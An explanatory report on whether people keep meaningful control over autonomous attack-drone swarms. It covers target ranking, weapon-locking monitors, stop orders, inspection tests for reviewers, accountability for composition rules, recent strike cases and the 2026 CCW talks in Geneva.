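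Consent also depends on what the person signing knew. Devitt argues that a patient's directive is less valid if the patient received misleading or incomplete information, and applies the same reasoning to commanders. A commander who signs without knowing that the swarm's software confuses caged civilian lorries with military ones has not really accepted that risk.

### What people and software decided in the Swedish test

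A Swedish test shows how much people can leave to software with a few settings. In a winter demonstration in 2026, a cheap attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. The software located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew the drone to it and dropped an explosive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

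People set the parameters of the drone's mission and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by to take over. According to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone also relied on a map a person had drawn. If the map marked where the drone could attack, a person chose the permitted area and the software chose the target within it.

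It is less clear how much choice the software had. Tom's Hardware also reports that the parameters were for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle. If there was only one on the range, the software only had to recognise a target that people had already chosen, which is much easier than choosing among vehicles in a town.

The search and strike left almost two minutes after the software had finished looking, which was easily enough for one person to check one target. But the mission didn't need any communication, so the design did not depend on a person seeing the target. The standby pilot was a safeguard only while the pilot's link to the drone worked.

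Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what appears to be a separate demonstration with another drone, and explains how such software ranks targets. A weighted formula scores each detected object, using criteria that people can configure for the mission. The drone pursues the object with the highest score and can switch to another mid-flight without human approval.

The weights can have effects that a commander doesn't expect. Suppose a formula gives 60% of the score to the value of the target type and 40% to the software's confidence in the identification. A missile launcher with the top value of 1 and a confidence of 60% scores 0.84. A radar vehicle with a value of 0.6 and a confidence of 95% scores 0.74. The drone would attack the supposed launcher, although its identification is much less certain. A minimum confidence should therefore be a separate condition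 for every target, so that a high value can't make up for a doubtful identification.

If Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it can also fly to the last known position and resume the pursuit when the software detects the target again. If a similar vehicle has parked there, the drone may attack that vehicle instead. The commander could limit this risk by setting how many seconds a target may be out of sight before the drone has to withdraw.

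### Monitors that block forbidden attacks

Limits in a document have no effect until something on the drone enforces them. A simple way to do this is to put a small, separate program, called a monitor, between the targeting software and the weapon. When the targeting software proposes an attack, the monitor checks that the target is inside the permitted area, that the permission has not expired, that the object's label is on the permitted list and was assigned with enough confidence, and that at least one permitted attack remains. If any check fails or gives no result, the weapon stays locked.

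The monitor can be as simple as a few hundred lines of code, while the targeting software contains a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers therefore have a better chance of proving that the monitor follows its rules. The targeting software should also have no way to change the monitor, so that an update to the targeting software can't loosen the monitor's limits.

But the monitor relies on what the drone reports. If an enemy fakes the satellite signal, a drone over a village may calculate that it is over farmland. Comparing the camera image with a stored map would help detect this. The drone's target labels are harder to check. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95% confidence when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A monitor that requires 90% confidence would allow that attack.

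Limiting the number of attacks is difficult in a swarm because no single drone makes all of them. Suppose the limit is 10 and each drone counts attacks using messages from the others. If jamming splits the swarm into two groups that can't communicate, each group could make 10 attacks, for a total of 20.

Designers can use digital permits to keep a swarm from exceeding its attack limit. For example, the operator issues ten permits, each good for one attack, and a drone without one cannot fire. When a drone passes its permit on, it deletes its own copy before sending it. A lost message then destroys the permit instead of duplicating it, so the swarm may make fewer than ten attacks but never more.

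### Releasing attacks ten at a time

Permits also let a commander release the 80 attacks in eight batches of ten. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

If each target has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 80 attacks will include 0.8 wrong ones on average, whether they are made in one batch or in eight batches of ten. A commander who stops after the first mistake will make fewer wrong attacks, but only by making fewer attacks, because a mistake in one batch does not make an error in the next more likely.

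A shared error is different because releasing attacks in batches can limit the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software fault makes every target wrong. If the force releases all 80 attacks at once, the fault produces 80 wrong attacks. If it releases ten first and someone notices the error before the second batch, the fault produces ten. Over many operations, the average number of wrong attacks per operation falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

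All of the benefit depends on someone noticing the fault. The table assumes that the fault has occurred and that people are equally likely to notice it after each batch.

| Chance of noticing after each batch | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 42 |
| 10% | 57 |
| 0% | 80 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because a disguise that fools the reviewers after the first batch will probably fool them after the second.

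The first strikes can provide information the software lacked when it chose the targets. Ammunition in lorry 37 would probably have exploded when the drone hit it, while groceries lying in the road would show that the identification was wrong. An attack drone destroys its own camera on impact, so the force has to keep another drone nearby to film the result.

The first batch should also resemble the rest. If the swarm attacks howitzers in open fields first, the results won't reveal a fault that affects only lorries. If 20 of the 80 targets are lorries, a random batch of ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing the safest targets first would put fewer civilians at risk in that batch, but it would give the commander false confidence about later batches.

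If ten reviewers each check one target per batch in 30 seconds, and communication takes 15 seconds, the force can verify and release a batch every 45 seconds. All 80 targets then take six minutes instead of two, but the work needs ten reviewers instead of 27. If they also spend 30 seconds looking at the results of each batch before starting the next, the total is nine and a half minutes. Very small batches are already practical, since the operator in the three-drone Florida test authorised the strikes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

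### What the swarm does when it loses contact

Someone has to decide before launch what the drones do if they lose the operator's signal. No choice is safe everywhere.

| Response | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | A person has approved this particular target, and it is far from civilians | Nobody can stop the attack if the situation changes |
| Circle and wait | The interruption is short | The battery runs down and the enemy shoots at the drone |
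| Fly home | The drone has enough power and a safe route | An enemy can end the attack by jamming the signal |
| Self-destruct in the air | The drone is over empty land | Wreckage falls on whoever is below |

Real drones respond differently to losing their radio link. Many Ukrainian ones continue towards the chosen target. The Danish company Nordic Wing says its Raptor destroys itself in the air if it loses its uplink for a prolonged period or cannot acquire its target, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Falling wreckage can kill people, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, so the drone's position should affect whether it continues or destroys itself.

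How long a loss of contact must last to count as "prolonged" matters as much as how the drone responds to it. Suppose the control station sends a signal every second and 40% of the signals go missing, the loss rate that Phillips and colleagues measured for messages outdoors. If each drone withdraws after five missed signals in a row, about half of the swarm will withdraw by accident within two minutes. If each waits for ten, fewer than 1% will. But a drone that waits for a minute will spend half of the decision window without supervision.

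A drone can also lose contact with its operator but not with other drones. The group could then go on dividing up targets that no person has seen. In another Scaleout test, engineers cut the connection to a ground computer, which kept analysing images at full speed and sent its records when the link returned. That is useful for reconnaissance, but a cautious rule for an armed swarm would forbid any new choices until contact returns. Drones could continue towards targets that a person has individually approved, if those targets are far from civilians.

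### How a stop order fails

Even with a good link, a stop order can come too late. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to send a picture to a reviewer and get an answer back, and a diving drone cannot turn away in its last five seconds. Nobody can react to anything that happens in the last 20 seconds before impact. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers 278 metres in that time, so it could be well outside the picture when the drone sends its last useful image and beside the target lorry when the warhead explodes.

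The order to stop may also reach only some of the drones, even if the operator repeats it, because messages get lost and the enemy may jam the link. Army Technology reports that Sweden has bought a reconnaissance and strike system with a remote self-destruct function, but the self-destruct command still has to reach the weapon.

If a stop order reaches only some of the drones, the swarm may also reassign their targets to drones that never received it. Suppose drone 12 receives the order and abandons target 37. If the software treats drone 12 as lost, it may give the target to drone 140, which didn't get the order. A stop order should therefore cancel the target as well as stop the drone, and every drone that receives it should repeat it to the others. The drones also need to confirm that the order is genuine, or the enemy could send a fake one.

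Permits are safer than stop orders when communication is bad, because a drone attacks if a stop order is lost but holds fire if a permit is lost. A commander who expects jamming should rely mainly on releasing small batches and keep the stop order for attacks already under way.

Operators may fail to use a veto even when it works. Devitt warns that operators who get used to machines they can't keep up with may feel powerless and avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, to escape blame. A commander could reduce this risk by promising beforehand not to punish mistaken stops and by having operators practise stops in training.

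### How a permission goes out of date

A commander may approve an area because it is empty, and people may then return. Suppose that a civilian enters the danger area around each of the 80 targets at random, once every 30 minutes on average. Two minutes after the last look, someone will have entered at about five of the targets. After ten minutes, someone will have entered at about 23, and after an hour at about 69. Some of those people will have left again, but the commander won't know which ones without another look.

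In the six-minute version, a reviewer who approved all 80 targets at the start would be relying on an old picture by the eighth batch, so reviewers should check each batch just before releasing it. Each permit also needs its own expiry time, perhaps 60 seconds for a lorry in a street and longer for a howitzer in an empty field.

Some changes are predictable, such as schools closing, markets opening and people leaving their shelters after an air-raid warning. A 20-minute permission that begins ten minutes before the end of the school day would fail the ICRC's test of allowing for foreseeable changes. Sari argues that the duty to verify continues after activation, and cites researchers who treat how long an advance assessment remains valid as an open question.

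### The military objection

Many officers would object that tight limits give up the speed they bought the swarm for. Army Technology describes the Swedish system as a way to close the gap between identifying a threat and attacking it. Janes reports that the German company Helsing and its partner say their swarm software could make missions about ten times faster. An enemy can also exploit the limits. If drones never attack within 300 metres of a house, howitzer crews will park beside houses, and the enemy will jam drones that fly home when they lose contact.

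Part of this objection is right. A rocket launcher that drives away within three minutes will escape a swarm that reaches it in the eighth batch. A force that obeys strict limits will lose some lawful targets, and its own soldiers may die as a result.

But the loss of speed is often smaller than it sounds. Helsing compares the swarm with one operator flying one drone and reviewing the images after the mission, so the comparison doesn't show that a 45-second check would cancel the swarm's advantage. A swarm that attacks 80 targets in six minutes is still very fast. The commander can also put the launchers in the first batch and leave parked lorries until last.

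Exploitation is harder to counter. Keeping the exact limits secret and changing them between missions would help, though an enemy who watches enough attacks will work some of them out. Using civilians as cover is illegal, but the attacker still has to consider the civilians' safety. When a howitzer crew parks beside a block of flats, the drones can report its position and leave the decision to a person, who may wait for the howitzer to move or choose a smaller weapon. Jamming is easier to counter, because drones that have individual approval for a howitzer in an empty field can finish the attack without a signal.

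## How to tell whether human control is real

A force can assign reviewers to its swarm, require permits and install a stop button, and still leave people with little influence over what the drones attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired every shot, but that control is far from meaningful. An operator who approves 80 target nominations because 80 boxes appeared on a screen is in much the same position.

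The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Many governments took an interest in it, partly because it was vague enough to suit different positions. An inspector who has to pass or fail a system needs a more precise standard.

### Three accounts of meaningful control

Horowitz and Scharre say that people must decide consciously to use the weapon and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and the force must have trained its operators to control it.

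This account starts from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and some missiles cannot be recalled. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as being in control, because a trained pilot understands what the missile will do and where it may fail. They reject a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons. The proposal would have required full awareness of the target area and a way to abort every attack, a standard that people firing catapults never met. The comparison with swarms is limited, because a catapult's stone lands roughly where someone aimed it, while a swarm may attack an object its commander never considered.

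In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, ICRAC members Amoroso and Tamburrini instead start with what the person is there to do. Human control should act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, ensure that somebody is accountable if the weapon breaks the law, and reserve decisions about people's lives, bodies and property for a human moral agent, even when those people are enemy soldiers.

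They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the targets and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

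Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default. They would allow level 3 against targets that people had already chosen during planning, or in places such as deserts where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles. They rule out level 5. They consider swarming a strong reason to require one of the levels with more human control, because it makes a weapon harder to predict.

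The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a third account, in which control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. Longo explains its two conditions, drawing on later work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. If a bus pulls up beside lorry 37, the drones should break off the attack, because their commander would want them to. Tracing means that at least one responsible person understands what the system can do, what effects it may have and their own part in producing them.

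### The accounts applied to the swarm

The three accounts agree more about a careful check of each target than about anything else.

| Account | Approving each target | Approving a plan | Setting limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed decisions | Enough if the reviewer has a usable picture and time to think about it | Can be enough for howitzers in open fields, but not for lorries whose loads nobody has seen | Enough only if the commander has good grounds to expect that every attack within the limits will be lawful |
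| Fail-safe, accountability and moral agency | Enough if people choose the targets; a yes-or-no approval is enough only in some settings | May be enough for fixed targets that people chose earlier, but not for vehicles that the swarm finds in a town | Never enough |
| Tracking and tracing | Enough if a rejection changes what the swarm does and somebody understands the system | Enough if new facts cancel the approval and the commander understands how the swarm makes its plan | Possible in principle, but the swarm itself must respond to every fact that matters |

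The accounts disagree most about whether limits alone are enough for human control. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for a fixed target in a known position. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that a weapon discovers in flight, and deeply problematic where civilians live, because the state still has a duty to protect those civilians but has given up its means of doing so.

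Their five levels describe what a person is allowed to do but not how well the person can do it, and this gap matters for swarms. Level 3 covers both a reviewer who studies one lorry for 30 seconds and a commander who approves all 80 targets with one tap. The contested district would call for level 2 by default, so even 27 careful reviewers might fall short if they could only accept or reject what the software proposed. Yet they would exercise far more control than one person who hurriedly picked ten targets from a menu.

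### Six things to inspect

None of the accounts sets a pass mark. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately avoid a fixed standard for how much information is enough, because the amount needed varies with the situation. An inspector can still use the accounts to write checks that a system could fail.

| Check | What to measure | Sign that control is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds between the picture appearing and the reviewer's answer | A lorry in a street gets no more time than a howitzer in a field |
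| Information shown | Whether another reviewer, with unlimited time, can reach the right answer from the same screen | Nobody can |
| Vetoes | How often reviewers reject nominations, and their reasons | Reviewers can't explain their rejections, or fear punishment for them |
| Planted errors | The share of deliberately wrong nominations that reviewers catch in exercises | Reviewers reject wrong and correct nominations equally often |
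| Stop orders | The share of drones that break off in an unannounced test, with jamming | The swarm attacks targets that somebody has rejected |
| Responsible person | Whether a named person can explain the composition rule and predict its results | Only the manufacturer can |

An average review time can hide rushed checks. If half the targets are howitzers in open fields and half are lorries in streets, an average of 30 seconds could mean 50 seconds for each howitzer and 10 for each lorry. The inspector should therefore look at how long reviewers spend on doubtful cases, such as the lorries.

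When a reviewer misjudges whether a lorry is military, showing a second reviewer the same screen helps find the cause. If the second reviewer can't tell either, more staff or time won't help, because the screen lacks the necessary information. If the second reviewer spots the mistake easily, the first probably had too little time or wasn't paying attention.

For the last check, the inspector could test whether the named person understands the composition rule, because a signature on the approval form doesn't show that. Before the swarm flies, the inspector could give the person ten simulated cases and ask what the swarm will do in each. In one, three of five drones label a lorry as military and the other two disagree. In another, the enemy shoots down a drone that was heading for an approved target. Someone who understands the rule should be able to answer correctly in every case.

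According to research by Sterz and colleagues, cited by Longo, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The overseer gets the power from a working stop order and the information from a good screen. Self-control is harder to inspect, but a force can at least measure how reviewers' performance changes when they are tired. Intentions depend partly on incentives. If commanders praise reviewers for the number of strikes they approve, reviewers have a reason to check less carefully.

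### Why a 100% approval rate proves nothing by itself

An inspector can learn little from a review team's approval rate without knowing how many nominations were wrong. A team that approves all 80 nominations may be inattentive, or all 80 may be correct. If the software wrongly nominates one target in 100, even a perfect team would approve all 80 in 45% of attacks. If it wrongly nominates five in 100, a perfect team would approve all 80 in only 1.7% of attacks.

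More data would help if the inspector knew the software's error rate from other tests. If that rate were 1%, a team that caught every error would have only a 0.03% chance of finding none in 800 nominations, so a team that approved all 800 would almost certainly have missed at least one.

Vetoing some target nominations doesn't prove that a team has real control. Suppose three teams each review 1,600 nominations over 20 exercises, and the organisers have deliberately made 80 of those nominations wrong.

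| Review team | Wrong nominations rejected, out of 80 | Correct nominations rejected, out of 1,520 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 6% at random | 5 | 91 | 94% |
| Checks carefully | 72 | 30 | 94% |

The random team and the careful team have the same approval rate, but only the careful team protects anyone. Judging reviewers by their veto rate could also encourage them to reject a few targets for appearance's sake. Planted errors show which team is careful because the organisers know the right answers.

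An inspector needs at least 29 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch more than 90% of errors of that kind. That assumes the reviewers catch all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%); if they miss one, the inspector needs 46 in total. Putting all of them on one list of 80 would be unrealistic and would soon make the reviewers suspicious of everything. At four per exercise, the test takes eight exercises without a miss or twelve with one.

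The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the software makes. Reviewers who spot an ice-cream van on the target list may still approve a civilian lorry with an anti-drone cage. People who know they are in an exercise may take more care than they would after weeks of combat, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. Organisers should run these tests only with drones that can't fire, because a planted error that reviewers miss in a real attack could kill someone.

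### Who answers for a composition rule

In the Lieber Institute article, Oktenli argues that choosing a composition rule is a legal decision as well as an engineering one, because it affects who can be held responsible for an attack.

When every drone in a small group must meet its own targeting threshold, responsibility is relatively easy to trace. Oktenli is referring to Ukrainian teams early in the war, where people confirmed the targets and recorded that they had. Responsibility is not necessarily as easy to trace when software makes the decisions. If five programs each report 95% confidence, the record contains five machine outputs and no human confirmation.

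Responsibility is harder to trace when an operation's success depends only on enough drones reaching their targets. No single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful, so investigators need a record of what the whole group did. When one drone leads and the others follow, investigators can start with the leader. They would need to find out whether the person who set its parameters understood what the followers would do.

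Oktenli cites a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which gives four reasons why accountability is difficult. The law is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, responsibility is spread among many people, and a commander may not be able to foresee what the system will do. Oktenli thinks better engineering can address only the last problem, and only partly.

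When nobody has settled responsibility beforehand, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Longo calls that person a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish took from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In the invented example, this could be a lone reviewer with 1.3 seconds per target. It would be unfair to blame that reviewer for missing the groceries in lorry 37 when an engineer chose the threshold and a commander chose the staffing.

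Oktenli wants the legal review of a new weapon to identify where human judgement enters in every mode of operation. The commander's legal adviser should also understand the composition rule in practical terms. For the swarm, the review should therefore identify who chose a majority vote over unanimity, who accepted the resulting error rate and who may change the rule during a mission. If the software may change it, the review has found a serious problem before any weapon is fired.

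### Why a faithful log cannot show that the sensors were right

Oktenli also wants every autonomous system to keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. A good record would show when the sensors agreed, the software's level of confidence, what influenced its decision, whether that decision changed along the way and when each step happened. An inspector could use it to measure review times, count vetoes and see whether drones obeyed a stop order.

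A swarm's decision log can't establish that the drones identified a target correctly. Suppose the log for target 37 shows that all five drones labelled a lorry as military with 96% confidence, that their vote was unanimous and that a reviewer approved the strike after 28 seconds. Every entry may be accurate, even if the lorry was carrying bread. If an identical lorry carrying shells under the same tarpaulin would have given the drones' sensors the same signals, the software would have produced the same labels and the system would have written the same log, so the log can't show which lorry the drones attacked.

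Investigators need evidence from outside the swarm, such as wreckage, witnesses or footage from another aircraft. Oktenli therefore treats accurate input data and honest record-keeping as separate obligations. Richard Moyes, who leads Article 36, says that human decisions stop being meaningful if people don't know where the information came from or how current it was. A log can at least record the source and age of each image. That would reveal a target file that nobody had updated for years, though it wouldn't prove that the image was right.

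The log also has to survive the strike. An attack drone may destroy its own memory on impact, and a jammed drone can't transmit its record beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that nobody can then verify what the drone saw or targeted, even afterward. That claim is somewhat too strong, since wreckage can reveal a lot, but the risk of losing the log is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

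### Two attacks that people say were autonomous

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't show how involved people were in an attack. Two cases from the war in Ukraine illustrate this.

The first is the ten-drone test near Bakhmut, in which AI identified the targets, according to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Kokhanovskyy knows the technology but also has a commercial interest in making it sound effective. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, though the account doesn't show that they divided targets among themselves.

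If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose where the drones attacked but had very little control over whom they attacked. The launch team seems to have understood exactly what it was releasing, so responsibility is easy to trace. Drones told to destroy everything they encounter don't respond to moral reasons, so they fail the tracking condition. They also operated at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject. Under Horowitz and Scharre's account, the attack might still count as under human control if a commander had solid evidence that only enemy fighters were in the area. Nobody has published such evidence, and an inspector should not pass the attack without it.

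The deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 involved a single Russian drone, so they are not evidence of how swarms make decisions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that people had programmed it to destroy a petrol station's propane tanks. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Accounts differ on whether an explosion or the wreckage killed the three civilians, but in both accounts the drone failed to clear an obstacle.

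This evidence is stronger because it includes physical remains as well as testimony. The drone apparently killed people because it flew badly, which complicates the claim that AI chose to kill civilians. Even a perfect check of the propane tanks would not have saved them. A working link might have let a pilot steer away or abort, but pilots also crash drones. The clearest human decision was to send an experimental weapon without a link towards a petrol station with people nearby. Investigators can judge that decision without knowing what the software detected.

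Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that cases like this leave a gap in criminal law, because the operators chose a type of target and not the people who died. Prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult when a weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight. But the attack may still violate the law of war, and Oktenli stresses that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts even when no individual goes to prison. Foreseeability also matters, since a commander who knows that a drone often hits buildings can't reasonably claim that the next crash was unforeseeable.

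### Whether command-level control is enough

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks people will have to supervise weapons without approving each strike. In 2014, a University of Birmingham commission he chaired doubted whether autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from combatants. He has since changed his mind, citing the speed of modern war and the arrival of generative AI, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which relays an interview with the Guardian.

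Omand proposes that a person set the drone's moral priorities before each mission by choosing how much weight to give each of six variables in its decision. The settings could include the expected percentage of civilians around a target. He believes the result could be ethically better than human decision-making, especially when people have only seconds to act. He has held senior posts in defence companies and advises Paladin Capital, an investment firm that backs cybersecurity companies, so he has a stake in the debate. But he also asks for safeguards that armed forces might otherwise leave out.

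Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, has said that a force must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. British policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement, which can mean setting the system's operating limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The United States argued in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note. A senior American special operations officer was more cautious, saying that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

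The argument about adversaries explains why a force might want faster weapons, but it doesn't show that those weapons will hit the right targets. Omand's argument is better because testers could check whether software misidentifies fewer targets than people who have adequate time and information. If it does, that is a reason to use it.

Moral settings chosen by an operator still leave the hardest part to the machine. Suppose an operator allows an attack only if at most 10% of the people near the target are civilians. The drone then has to count everyone and classify each person correctly. The setting would also treat one civilian among nine soldiers the same as ten civilians among 90 soldiers, although the second attack endangers ten times as many civilians.

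Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls Omand's position as ridiculous as it is dangerous. He says AI only processes data and cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. Cole is right that neither a confidence score nor a weighted sum is a moral judgement. But he goes too far if he means that software can't make any useful distinctions, since a weapon may recognise a particular radar signal very reliably.

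The ICRC bases its case mainly on whether people can predict and limit what a weapon does. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) renews its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and adds that police forces, criminals and terrorists could acquire weapons that target people. To show why other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service.

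The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful control, and that users must understand how a system functions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would add liability for the companies that build these weapons.

These positions partly overlap. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC told the Geneva experts in September 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Limits on area, time and target type can therefore provide real control if they make the effects predictable enough. Omand would probably agree, but he trusts software to handle far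 more complicated surroundings than the ICRC does.

Tests can help resolve disagreements about how accurate a machine is, but not about whether it should have the authority to kill. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish between treating human control as a way to comply with the law of war and treating it as a separate requirement. If it is only a way to comply, good enough software could make human approval of each strike unnecessary. But a lower error rate wouldn't settle the matter for someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill.

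### What states have agreed in Geneva

Governments have argued about the same questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

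Their draft relied on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint reported in March 2026 that this was meant to ensure that weapons which select and attack targets without human intervention comply with the law. The phrase did not specify when people had to exercise that control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether control could sometimes be indirect, for instance before a system selects its target. If so, setting limits for a swarm could satisfy the requirement even if nobody saw the 80 nominations.

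In September 2026 the experts changed the wording to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because air defences may have only seconds to respond. Bangladesh worried that allowing indirect control would reduce human involvement to a remote procedure. Human Rights Watch had asked states, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control.

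The draft also called for practical measures that resemble parts of the inspection above: a responsible chain of command, limits on how the weapon operates, a rule that only people may change its targets and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate it. The ICRC regarded these measures as a minimum but acknowledged that they set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met.

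The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An inspector would need these properties to check whether a commander could foresee a swarm's behaviour and reconstruct it afterwards.

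Before the adoption, the chair also explained, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, when a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. It does so only if the people responsible for the attack have determined the group themselves. Naming a class and letting the system find its members is not enough, so a swarm that hunts for howitzers would count as autonomous. One-tap approval of a list that software has assembled is less clear, as it is under the American directive. On a strict reading, the software determined the group and the operator only accepted it.

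States still disagree about what the agreed wording on human control requires. Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

When the conference met in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on new rules, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument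 within two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that, according to the conference president, some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

The experts have yet to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Some observers want states to consider a separate process that no single country could block. Existing law still applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify how many planted errors a swarm's reviewers must catch or how many drones must obey a stop order.
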